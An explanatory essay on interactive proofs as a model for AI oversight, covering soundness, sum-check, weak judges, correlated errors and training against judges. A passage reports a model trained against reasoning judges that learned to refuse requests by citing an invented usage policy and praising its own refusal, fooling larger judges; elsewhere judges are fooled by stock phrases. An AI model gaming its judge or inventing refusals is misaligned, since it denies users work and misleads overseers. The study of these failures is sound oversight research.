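# Why a single weak verifier fails on hard tasks, and how protocols with several provers are meant to help

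## What a verifier of limited means is asked to guarantee

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which one party, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that a claim is true. The prover may have great skill and computing power, but nobody has reason to trust it. The verifier, which accepts or rejects the claim, is trusted but has little time, computing power or expertise. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and independently Babai, introduced the idea into complexity theory in 1985, treating both parties as abstract machines. Irving, Christiano and Amodei brought it to AI safety in 2018, where the prover is usually an AI model and the verifier is a person or a procedure that needs little computation and occasionally consults a person. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) starts from an everyday case in which a language model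 gives its user an argument that the user could not have produced, and the user must decide whether to accept the conclusion.

This division of labour makes sense only where checking takes less work than solving, as it often does. A hard sudoku can take an hour to fill in, but checking the finished grid only requires looking at the printed clues and each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand is tedious, but multiplying 83 by 97 to check them is easy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the board game Go as an example from machine learning. No human player could have told the program AlphaZero which move to make next, but its developers could train it past human level because a computer can easily work out who has won a finished game.

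For other problems, the advantage shrinks or disappears. Someone who claims that a sudoku has no solution can't show a finished grid as proof. A long legal contract is hard to check for a different reason. Its correctness depends on how people would read each passage, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. The obvious way to check a contract is to have an expert read all of it, but that is most of the work the AI model was supposed to save.

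### Completeness and soundness

The standard definition puts two demands on the verifier. In the form that Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, give it, the verifier must run in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim, and it may toss coins. Then:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, there is a prover that makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
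- Soundness: if the claim is false, then whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3.

Completeness and soundness are each trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. Completeness needs only one honest prover that succeeds, whereas soundness has to hold against every strategy a dishonest prover might try. The probabilities are over the verifier's own coin tosses, not over a population of claims, so the bound of 1/3 applies to each false claim separately, including the one a dishonest prover would pick.

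The soundness error is the highest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim. The error bound need not be one third. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) allows separate completeness and soundness errors and requires only that they add up to less than 1, which means that the verifier must accept an honestly defended true claim more often than any false one. The verifier can then run the protocol many times and base its decision on how often the runs end in acceptance, which makes both errors fall exponentially with the number of runs.

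Arora and Barak show that a verifier gains nothing from conversation unless it tosses random coins. Without them, a prover could work out every question in advance and write down the whole dialogue for the verifier to read. Requiring a soundness error of exactly zero also removes any gain from conversation. A verifier who wants more than a written proof can offer therefore has to accept a small chance of being fooled.

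### Telling two graphs apart

The usual first example uses graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by writing down the renumbering. Showing that they are not is harder, because it means ruling out every renumbering, and graphs of 20 points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. Bun (2023) notes in *Arthur-Merlin Proofs* that Babai found a far faster method than trying them all, though it is still slower than polynomial time. Nobody knows a short written certificate that works for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs.

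A short conversation is enough. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, randomly shuffles the numbering of its points, and sends the result to the prover. The prover must say which graph the shuffled copy came from, and the verifier accepts if the answer is correct.

The verifier does nothing harder in this protocol than shuffle a list. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled copy is isomorphic to exactly one of them, and a sufficiently powerful prover always names the right one, so completeness is perfect. If the claim is false and the graphs are isomorphic, a random shuffle of the first has the same distribution as a random shuffle of the second, so the copy holds no information about the coin. The prover can then only guess, and it is right with probability 1/2 no matter how much computing power it has.

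One round leaves a soundness error of 1/2, which is too high. If the verifier plays k rounds and accepts only when every answer is right, a cheating prover succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Two rounds are enough to satisfy the definition, and twenty bring the error below one in a million. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use 24 challenges in a benchmark where AI agents act as provers, which gives a soundness error of 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 17 million. The extra rounds don't hurt an honest prover here because it never fails one. When an honest prover sometimes fails, the verifier has to tolerate some wrong answers. Another protocol in the same benchmark runs 128 challenges and accepts after 64 successes.

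The error falls to 2⁻ᵏ only if each round uses fresh randomness that the prover cannot predict. If the verifier sends the same shuffled copy twenty times, a prover that guessed right once is right twenty times, and the error stays at 1/2. If the prover can foresee the coin, it passes every round. More precisely, the bounds multiply if the chance of passing the next round stays at or below 1/2 whatever happened in earlier rounds. Asking one language model twenty times to judge an argument does not meet this condition, because if it misses a flaw once, it will probably miss it again.

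Surprisingly, the verifier doesn't need to keep its coins secret after tossing them. Goldwasser and Sipser proved that any protocol with hidden coins has a counterpart, at most two rounds longer, in which the verifier shows each coin as soon as it falls. For graphs, the new protocol replaces the guessing game with a count. Setting aside graphs with internal symmetries, renumbering two isomorphic graphs of n points yields n! different graphs, and renumbering two non-isomorphic ones yields twice as many. The verifier announces random targets, and the prover can find a graph that matches a target more often if the set is the larger one. The prover must still not know the targets before the verifier announces them. A scheme meant for AI oversight in Goldwasser and Kalai's *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) has a similar requirement, and uses a private key to hide from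 the prover which answers the verifier will check.

### Which provers the guarantee covers

The graph protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Many practical schemes are sound only against provers that run in polynomial time. In *Verifiable Computing*, Thaler calls these schemes "arguments" and reserves the word "proof" for protocols that are sound against every prover. Goldwasser and Kalai's scheme is an argument, and its soundness assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain systems of linear equations with added noise. This weaker guarantee lets the verifier check a short proof without interacting with the prover.

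Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) construct both proofs and arguments in *How to Avoid Debate*. They remark that even powerful AI models are computationally bounded, so the weaker guarantee of an argument is still useful. Unlike a proof, which stays sound as provers improve, an argument stays sound only until some prover finds a fast way to solve the hard problem it relies on.

The textbook definition of completeness requires only that a suitable prover exist, and that prover may need more computing time than any real system has. Shu and colleagues' benchmark gives an idea of the gap between such a prover and real ones. All its claims are true, and 40 cases require several rounds of interaction within a ten-minute limit. GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the verifier in 24 of those cases and Kimi K3 in 3. Some failures had little to do with mathematics, since GPT-5.6 Terra went from 9 successes to 14 when the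 researchers added practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission. A real agent's failure to convince a sound verifier is therefore rather weak evidence that its claim was false.

### From proof systems to real judges

A judge here means a person or language model that plays the verifier in an experiment. Its needless rejections weaken completeness and its missed flaws weaken soundness, as *Trust but Verify* (2026) sets out for a language model with fixed weights. The share of right answers that a judge accepts therefore estimates its completeness. The share of wrong answers that it accepts, called its false acceptance rate, corresponds to the soundness error.

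A judge's measured false acceptance rate is at best a lower bound on its soundness error. The measured rate is an average over a collection of wrong answers, often produced by someone who wasn't trying to deceive this particular judge, while the soundness error is the maximum over all false claims and all provers. Suppose a judge accepts 5 of 100 wrong answers. If those five share a feature, such as a confident opening sentence, a prover that learns to supply it may get nearly everything accepted. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites language-model judges that failed this way, with false acceptance rates as high as 95.1% when an answer contained only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase.

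Hammond and Adam-Day make the same distinction for a verifier that learns to check code. A verifier trained to minimise average error is usually right on new programs, but a prover may still have an incorrect program that fools it. Training against the worst case aims for a low chance of error on every program, but a finite data set can only provide the worst case among its examples.

A true worst-case bound has to come from the structure of the task. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a conference schedule that a language model presents as free of conflicts. The organiser lists all J requirements beforehand (this speaker is available, those two sessions do not overlap), draws one at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, the check finds it with probability at least 1/J. This bound holds whatever argument the model gives and requires no calibration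 data.

A human verifier may also make mistakes when carrying out a check. If a correctly executed check lets a false claim pass with probability at most q, and the human executes it correctly with probability at least c, the bound for the check as actually performed rises to 1 − c(1 − q). With q = 1/2 and c = 0.9, the bound is 0.55, and twenty rounds still limit the soundness error to about one in 156,000. Completeness suffers much more. If any failed check means rejection, a true claim with a flawless prover is guaranteed only a 0.9²⁰ chance, about 12%, of passing all twenty, so more checking is not always better when the verifier is fallible.

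Some schemes deliberately set different standards for soundness and completeness. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Self-Proving Models of Amit and colleagues require soundness against every prover but measure completeness as an average over inputs. That seems reasonable, since an honest prover does not look for inputs on which it will fail.

### Problem classes and the oracle

Complexity theorists measure what a protocol can do by the class of yes/no problems it can settle. Three classes recur in this literature:

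- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a verifier can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- NEXP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, but one that may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check.

A verifier that reads a single written proof without tossing coins can handle problems in NP. If it can question one prover with random challenges, it can handle all of PSPACE, which contains NP. Shamir published this theorem in 1992. It is written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs.

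These classes cover problems with exact mathematical definitions, but a question like "does this clause protect the buyer?" has no such definition. Theorists include such questions by adding an oracle, a source of answers that the parties can query but not inspect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define an oracle as a function that takes a question written as a string of bits and returns 0 or 1 in a single step. It can stand for a person's judgement, a database or a web search. When it stands for a person's judgement, the verifier needs to query it as few times as possible, because each query takes up that person's time. The provers answer the same questions from what they have learned about human judgement, without taking up anyone's time.

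The model idealises people by treating the oracle's answer as correct by definition. If human judges share a mistake, a protocol built on their judgement will reproduce it. Adding an oracle can also make a theorem fail. A result relativises if it still holds when any oracle is added, and IP = PSPACE does not relativise.

### The audit example

One example will let us compare the protocols. A company is up for sale, and an AI model has gone through its 1,024 supplier contracts and reported that none of them blocks the deal. This conclusion depends on a yes/no judgement for each contract about whether it permits the sale, and it is true only if all 1,024 answers are "yes". An expert needs about five minutes to check each judgement, so checking them all would take about 85 hours. The verifier has 100 minutes, enough to check 20.

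Formally, the expert is the oracle, and the verifier can query it 20 times. Reading the prover's messages and doing arithmetic don't count towards this limit, and the expert's answers are treated as correct. The prover knows all 1,024 true answers and the verifier's method, but can't predict the verifier's random choices. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a correct, honestly defended report with probability at least 2/3. Soundness means that it accepts a report containing even one wrong judgement with probability at most 1/3, wherever a dishonest prover puts the error.

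This example is deliberately difficult. Its result depends on every oracle answer, and Chen and colleagues single out computations of this kind as ones on which a verifier with few queries fails. Goldwasser and Kalai describe how a prover can deceive such a verifier by changing one answer and carrying out every other step correctly. The lie is then detectable only at that one point, which the verifier may never inspect.

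## A single judge checking a stronger model

The simplest arrangement has one verifier and nobody to point it towards mistakes. In the audit example, the verifier can pick 20 of the 1,024 contracts at random, check them, and accept the report if all 20 permit the sale. A correct report always passes. If only one judgement in the report is wrong, the sample includes that contract with probability 20/1,024, just under 2%, so the verifier accepts the false report 98% of the time. The definition of soundness allows at most a third. To meet that limit by random sampling, the verifier would have to check 683 contracts, which takes about 57 hours.

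Sampling works much better against a careless prover than against one that changes a single answer, which runs almost no risk of rejection. If 55 of the 1,024 judgements (about 5%) were wrong, a sample of 20 would include at least one of the errors two times out of three.

To make better use of the expert's time, the verifier might first have a language model screen all 1,024 contracts. If the model gets each one wrong with probability 10%, it flags about 102 harmless contracts and has a 90% chance of flagging the bad one. The expert has time for 20 of the 103 or so flagged contracts, so the chance of finding the bad one rises from 2% to about 17%, which is still far below two thirds. This figure also assumes that the bad contract is a typical one. Soundness has to hold for every false report, including one whose bad contract uses wording that the model always misreads. An expert who looks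 only at flagged contracts would never see that contract.

### The ceiling on accepted answers

A judge's two error rates are not enough to tell a user how far to trust an answer that the judge has accepted. That also depends on how often the model is right in the first place. Let p be the model's solve rate (the share of its answers that are correct), τ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. A share τp of all answers is then both correct and accepted, and a share f(1 − p) is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are correct, called precision, is

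τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

For example, a judge with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1 accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Given 1,000 answers to questions that the model solves 20% of the time, it accepts 180 of the 200 correct answers and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so its precision is 180/260, or 69%. On harder questions with a solve rate of 2%, it accepts 18 of the 20 correct answers and 98 of the 980 wrong ones, and precision drops to 16%. The judge is as accurate as before, but wrong answers now outnumber correct ones by 49 to 1, and an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only τ/f, which is 9.

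Recognising more of the correct answers would hardly help, because precision would be only 17% even if the judge accepted all of them (τ = 1). For nine in ten accepted answers to be correct at this solve rate, f would have to fall from 10% to 0.2%.

Drawing more answers doesn't get round the problem either. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the success rate of a system that draws N answers to a question and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that the judge accepts any given answer, and the answers are independent of each other, the submitted answer is correct with probability

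precision × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The second factor is the chance that the judge accepts at least one answer. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the system's success rate approaches the judge's precision but can't exceed it. At a solve rate of 2%, a batch of 100 answers contains a correct one 87% of the time, but the system submits a correct one only 16% of the time.

Real systems show similar gaps. Iyengar analyses 10,000 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to each of 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer in the batch is correct, reaches 98%. The accuracy of a system that submits the most common answer in the batch levels off near 43%.

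Adding a judge can lower the success rate when there is only one answer to judge. In Iyengar's data on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, an AI agent's single attempts resolved 32.5% of issues. Filtering those attempts through a language-model verifier reduced the figure to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt.

The ceiling applies to a judge that only accepts or rejects answers. If the judge gives scores and the system submits the highest-scoring answer, the limit becomes the precision at the top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than the average. On SWE-Bench Verified, submitting the highest-scoring answer beat every fixed pass mark once the agent had at least two attempts.

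### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

The false acceptance rate f depends on which model made the mistakes as well as on the judge. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, each with a few automatic tests that a program must pass. Iyengar used these tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests 1.5% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, false acceptance rose with ability (rank correlation 0.97). This confirms a 2024 result by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan.

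Language-model judges have the same problem. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers on 12 benchmarks. As the model giving the answers got stronger, the judges caught far fewer of its errors and recognised only slightly more of its correct answers. Separately, on harder problems the judges accepted fewer of the correct answers, while their ability to spot wrong ones showed no clear trend. Hard problems therefore lower both p and τ in the formula above.

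A better prover can therefore leave precision no higher. If a better model doubles the solve rate from 20% to 40%, but its mistakes are plausible enough to triple f from 0.1 to 0.3, precision goes from 69% to 67%. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect with Google's Gemma2, where the gap between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions shrank by 76% when GPT-4o filtered the answers. A better judge doesn't always help either. GPT-4o was no more useful as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when strong models gave the answers or the problems were very easy or very hard, and neither judge helped much in those cases.

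For judges that give scores, changing the pass mark can undo the effect. Iyengar compared 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 let through more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion one. When the pass mark was set separately for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would give. Setting the mark this way requires a sample of answers known to be correct, which may be hard to get on tasks where the model is more capable than its overseers.

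### Why asking again does not work like repeating a proof

Twenty rounds of the graph protocol reduce the soundness error to below one in a million. If a judge's false acceptance rate fell the same way, the ceiling would nearly disappear. Even at a solve rate of 2%, only about 1 in 20,000 accepted answers would be wrong.

But that protocol uses a new random question in each round. Calling a judge a second time repeats the same question about the same answer, so only the randomness in the judge's output changes.

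Iyengar describes the difference by giving each answer a propensity q, the share of judge calls that would accept it. Consider two judges that both have f = 0.1. For the first, every wrong answer has q = 0.1. If the verifier requires 20 acceptances out of 20 calls, a wrong answer gets through once in 10²⁰ cases. For the second, a tenth of all wrong answers have q = 1 and the rest have q = 0, so the verifier lets through 10% of wrong answers however many acceptances it requires. Calling each judge once per answer cannot show which kind it is. Soundness concerns the worst false claim, so a single wrong answer with q = 1 gives a judge a soundness error of 1, however many times the verifier calls it.

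Real judges fall between these two kinds, and on some tasks they are close to the second. Iyengar had eight language models judge 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. On average, a judge accepted 51% of the wrong answers. Six or more of the eight judges accepted the same wrong answer in a third of cases, compared with about 15% if they had erred independently at that rate.

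Taking a majority vote over many calls pushes each answer towards whichever verdict most calls give it. A wrong answer with q = 0.75 passes a majority of nine calls 95% of the time. One with q = 0.05 almost never passes. Whether voting helps overall depends on the balance. Let Tₖ and Fₖ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a majority of k calls accepts. Going from one call to k calls lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

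Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁,

that is, when voting multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

Iyengar illustrates this with two cases at a solve rate of 40%. In the first, 60% of wrong answers have q = 0.75 and the rest have q = 0.05, while 90% of correct answers always pass and 10% never do. As the number of calls grows, false acceptance rises from 47% to 60%, true acceptance stays at 90%, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. In the second, the wrong answers are the same but every correct answer has q = 0.6. Voting then raises true acceptance from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% despite the same increase in false acceptance.

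Both patterns occurred in practice. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% in relative terms and of correct ones by 2.6%. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average drop was so small that the final success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones by 7%. The ceiling rose on 86% of the questions, and with 64 candidate answers per question the success rate improved by 4.8 percentage points. Extra calls remove a judge's random errors but not the ones it makes nearly every time, so whoever runs the judge has to measure which kind dominates on the task.

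### Pooling different judges

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found almost no gain from combining small language models as judges, even though different judges might make different mistakes. It tested 16 models across mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, gave the right verdict 89.55% of the time. The best of the ten possible three-judge juries drawn from the top five judges reached 89.61%. The difference of 0.06 points is half the standard error of such a measurement.

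The explanation is a standard formula. If K judges each err with probability ε, and their errors have an average correlation ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

With ρ = 0, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of judges. With ρ = 0.5, nine judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.8 independent ones would, and no panel can do better than two independent judges. The same formula applies to human juries. The best judges in this experiment shared most of their mistakes, even though each could see the correct answer and only had to compare it with the one under review. Judging is harder without an answer key, and there is little reason to expect the judges' mistakes to overlap less.

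Laddha and colleagues had three judges read and criticise one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, and in every configuration the group did worse than its best member alone. They suggest that a judge that had been right can switch after reading a confident wrong verdict.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, got a much better result from a panel of verifiers. Their method, Weaver, combines 33 reward models and language-model judges to pick one of 100 candidate answers. Averaged over four benchmarks, its pick was correct 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for choosing the most common answer and 69.1% for averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%.

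Weaver's advantage comes from weighting the verifiers by their accuracy, which varied widely. The usual way to find the weights is to test each verifier on many questions with known answers. Weaver needs only a handful of these, mainly to estimate how often the model is right, and it estimates the verifiers' accuracies from how often they agree. This method assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent given whether an answer is correct, so that any agreement beyond chance comes from both verifiers tracking the truth. If verifiers share a blind spot, they also agree when they are wrong, and the method overestimates their accuracy.

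Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the gains shrink as they add verifiers, because the biases of the later ones overlap with those of the earlier ones on hard questions. The method also struggled on a set of olympiad problems where correct answers were rare, as expected from the formula for precision. The gains don't carry over everywhere. Weaver's pick was correct 72.1% of the time on one selection of GPQA questions. But on a larger selection, with answers from a slightly older Llama model, Iyengar found that submitting the answer with the highest Weaver score succeeded only about 43% of the time, which was worse than using a single call to a random judge.

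The two studies of panels are compatible. Laddha and colleagues pooled a few judges that were about equally good and wrong in the same places, so there was little to gain. Weaver used a large collection of judges that varied in quality, so knowing which ones to trust helped a lot. Neither study tested its panel on answers designed to fool it.

A blind spot can come from the task description as well as from similar training. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted one misleading sentence into programming problems without changing what a correct program had to do. A model wrote 64 programs for each problem and a verifier wrote tests, both from the same misleading description, and the system submitted the program that did best on the tests. In all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, the submitted program was correct less often than with the original description, by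 4 to 14 percentage points. Inserting a true but irrelevant sentence instead had little effect on the tests.

Much of the damage was on the verifier's side. If the false sentence says that a list never contains negative numbers, a programmer who believes it may take a shortcut that fails on negative numbers, and a tester who believes it won't try any. The share of tests that contradicted the false premise fell by 9.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 18.9 points for a 32-billion-parameter one, so the more capable model was no better protected. When He and colleagues kept the same candidate programs but removed the false sentence from the verifier's instructions, the system chose a wrong program over a correct one less often.

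### When the model trains against its judge

The error rates above all come from answers that a model produced without regard to the judge, so they may not hold when the judge's verdict decides which answers are kept. Suppose a judge always accepts 1% of a model's wrong answers and always rejects the rest. A wrong answer picked at random has a 1% chance of being accepted, but a prover that can first test its answers on a copy of the judge has a 95% chance of finding a wrong one that the judge accepts within 300 attempts. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely, does this search during training, and the model learns to produce the wrong answers that the judge accepted.

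Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied the effect under controlled conditions. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality and had it score answers from 0 to 9. Then they trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained on the large model's reasoning and reasoned in writing first. On a fixed set of answers, the two kinds agreed with the large model about equally well. Finally, they trained small language models to earn high scores from the small judges and had gpt-oss-120b assess the results.

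Judges that did not reason led to ordinary reward hacking. The model's scores from its own judge kept rising while its scores from the large model began to fall, so an overseer who kept a stronger judge in reserve would have noticed the problem.

With reasoning judges, the large model's scores also rose to very high levels. The trained model had learned to refuse the user's request by citing a usage policy invented to fit it, and to add an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate, rather than to do its job well. This worked even though the scoring instructions contained a rule and formatting safeguards against answers written to win points. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained in this way beat Google's Gemini-2.0-flash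 about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger systems.

This trick may not fool newer judges. It is more worrying that a weak model, trained against a judge of only 4 billion parameters, found a flaw that much larger judges shared, so the reserve judge did not detect the problem. The judges' accuracy before training did not reveal it either, because the two kinds of judge had looked so similar. Liu and colleagues found it by reading the outputs.

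### Judging work that has no answer key

Researchers could compute τ and f in most of these experiments because somebody knew the right answers. Much of the work that people would like to hand over to AI systems has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined one such case, whether models can tell a promising safety research proposal from a poor one. If they can't, it is hard to see how they could oversee automated safety research.

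The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, all written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest were within the range expected from guessing.

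Even the 60% could be due to chance. If 19 models all guessed independently, at least one would score that far above 50% about a third of the time. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence that it wasn't just guessing.

These scores measure agreement with experts, and the experts may be wrong. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A researcher spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and a reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. So the results don't establish that models have poor research judgement. But when experts disagree this much, nobody can say what a judge's false acceptance rate is, and that problem comes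 before the ceiling.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question improved by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

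### Four ways to accept a false claim

A single judge can fail for different reasons, which call for different remedies. In the audit example, the expert would recognise the bad contract immediately but never opens it, so a wiser expert would do no better. Only more checks, or a way to direct them to the right contract, would raise the 2%.

Judges that share a blind spot can check every item and still miss the same error. Suppose the verifier has eight language models each check all 1,024 contracts, and all eight misread the same clause in the bad contract. That contract then passes all eight checks. Adding another judge with the same blind spot wouldn't help, but adding one that works from different information might. The audit example excludes this failure by treating the expert's answers as correct, which no real audit can do.

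Persuasion occurs when a judge accepts a claim because of how the prover presents it, but would reject it on the evidence alone. A test for persuasion would keep the claim and the evidence fixed and vary only the presentation. The swapped proposals in TASTE come close to this, although nobody there was trying to persuade anyone. Laddha and colleagues changed the judge's instructions instead. Telling an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge to be lenient lowered its accuracy by 10 points, while Qwen3-14B lost 0.1. This suggests that judges differ greatly in how easily framing sways them, but the framing didn't come from a prover with something to gain, so the result is only weak evidence of how they would respond to one.

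Training can select for errors that exploit any of these weaknesses, even if the model has no intent to deceive. A model that is rewarded whenever its report passes will drift towards the false reports its verifier tends to miss. The false acceptance rate then rises, so a rate measured before training gives little assurance. The crude method from the start of the section has one advantage here, because training cannot help the model predict a random sample. An expert who checks 20 contracts at random finds a single bad one 2% of the time, however long the model trains. The screening judge raises that to 17% on typical contracts, but training against it could push the figure down to zero.

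## One prover under questioning, and where human judgement breaks the proof

The judges in the previous section read finished answers and did not question the model. A verifier that questions the prover can do much more, provided its questions depend on coin tosses the prover cannot predict. The standard example is the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check a sum of a million terms while computing only one value of the function being summed.

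### Checking a sum without adding it up

Take the function f(x, y) = xy + x, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Its four values are f(0,0) = 0, f(0,1) = 0, f(1,0) = 1 and f(1,1) = 2, so the true sum is 3. A dishonest prover claims it is 4. Adding four numbers is easy, but with 20 variables the sum would have 1,048,576 terms, so the verifier needs a method that avoids adding them all.

All arithmetic is modulo 101, so the numbers start again at 0 after 100, and 102 counts as 1. Because 101 is prime, the usual rules of algebra still hold, including division by anything except 0. The formula xy + x also has a value for every x and y from 0 to 100. The sum doesn't include these extra values, but the verifier uses them to catch false claims by the prover.

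In the first round, the prover sums f over y and leaves x as a variable. The true result is f(x,0) + f(x,1) = x + 2x = 3x. The verifier checks that the polynomial it receives has degree at most 1, as f does in x, and that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total. An honest prover sends 3x and passes, since 0 + 3 = 3. A prover that claims 4 can't send 3x, because the total would be wrong. It must send some other polynomial ax + b with b + (a + b) = 4, such as 2x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3.

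Two different straight lines cross at most once, even modulo 101. The prover's polynomial, 2x + 1, agrees with the true one, 3x, only at x = 1. The verifier now picks a random number from 0 to 100. Whichever false polynomial the prover sent, the chance that it agrees with 3x at that number is at most 1/101. Suppose the verifier picks 5. The prover's polynomial gives 11, but the true value is 15, so the prover must now defend the false claim that f(5,0) + f(5,1) = 11.

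In the second round, the prover sends a polynomial in y that is supposed to equal f(5, y). The true polynomial is 5y + 5, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 15 instead of the required 11, so the prover has to send a false one, such as y + 5. This again agrees with the true polynomial at only one point, here y = 0. The verifier randomly picks y = 7, where the prover's polynomial gives 12. It then computes f(5, 7) = 35 + 5 = 40 from the original formula and rejects.

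The verifier accepts the false claim only if one of the two random picks is a point of agreement. Each pick has at most a 1/101 chance of this, so the soundness error is at most 2/101, just under 2%. An honest prover always passes.

The same reasoning gives a soundness error of at most nd/p for n variables, degree at most d in each, and a prime modulus p. The modulus must also exceed the range of possible sums, because modulo 101 a claim of 104 would be the same as the true answer, 3. For 20 variables, degree 1 and terms that are all 0 or 1, a prime just above 1,048,576 is large enough. The verifier then reads 20 short polynomials, evaluates the function once, and accepts a false total at most about once in 52,000 attempts.

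The check is reliable only if the prover sends its polynomial before it learns the random number. A prover that knew the verifier would pick 5 could send 59x + 23. Its values at 0 and 1 are 23 and 82, which add up to 105, or 4 modulo 101. At x = 5 it equals 15 modulo 101, which is also the true polynomial's value, so the prover could answer honestly from then on and the verifier would accept the false total. A written proof, composed in advance, would have to include answers for every number the verifier might pick, and with 20 variables that would take far more writing than the sum itself.

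### From sums to PSPACE

Sum-check can settle questions of logic once they are rewritten as arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). A whole formula becomes a polynomial that equals 1 for each combination of values that makes the formula true and 0 for the rest. Summing the polynomial over all combinations gives the number of solutions.

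A prover can use this to show that a sudoku has no solution, which it can't do by presenting a finished grid. The prover and verifier write the rules and the printed clues as a formula, the prover claims that the sum is 0, and they run sum-check.

*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, 1992) showed that an interactive proof can establish that a formula has no solution. Before this technique existed, most theorists believed that was impossible and that interactive proofs could do little more than written ones. The paper's protocol checks the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is a sum of products that each take one entry from every row and every column. A table with 20 rows has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, such products.

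The verifier breaks the claim about the large table into claims about smaller ones, then merges those claims two at a time. To merge claims about tables C and D, it uses the table C + x(D − C), which is C at x = 0 and D at x = 1. The permanent of this table is a polynomial in x. The prover sends the polynomial, and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 match the two claims. The verifier then picks a random x, which leaves a single claim about the permanent of the table at that x. If either original claim was false, the new one is almost certainly false too. Repeating these steps leaves a table with one entry, which the verifier can read directly. With 20 rows and a modulus above 20!, the total soundness error is below one in 10¹⁴.

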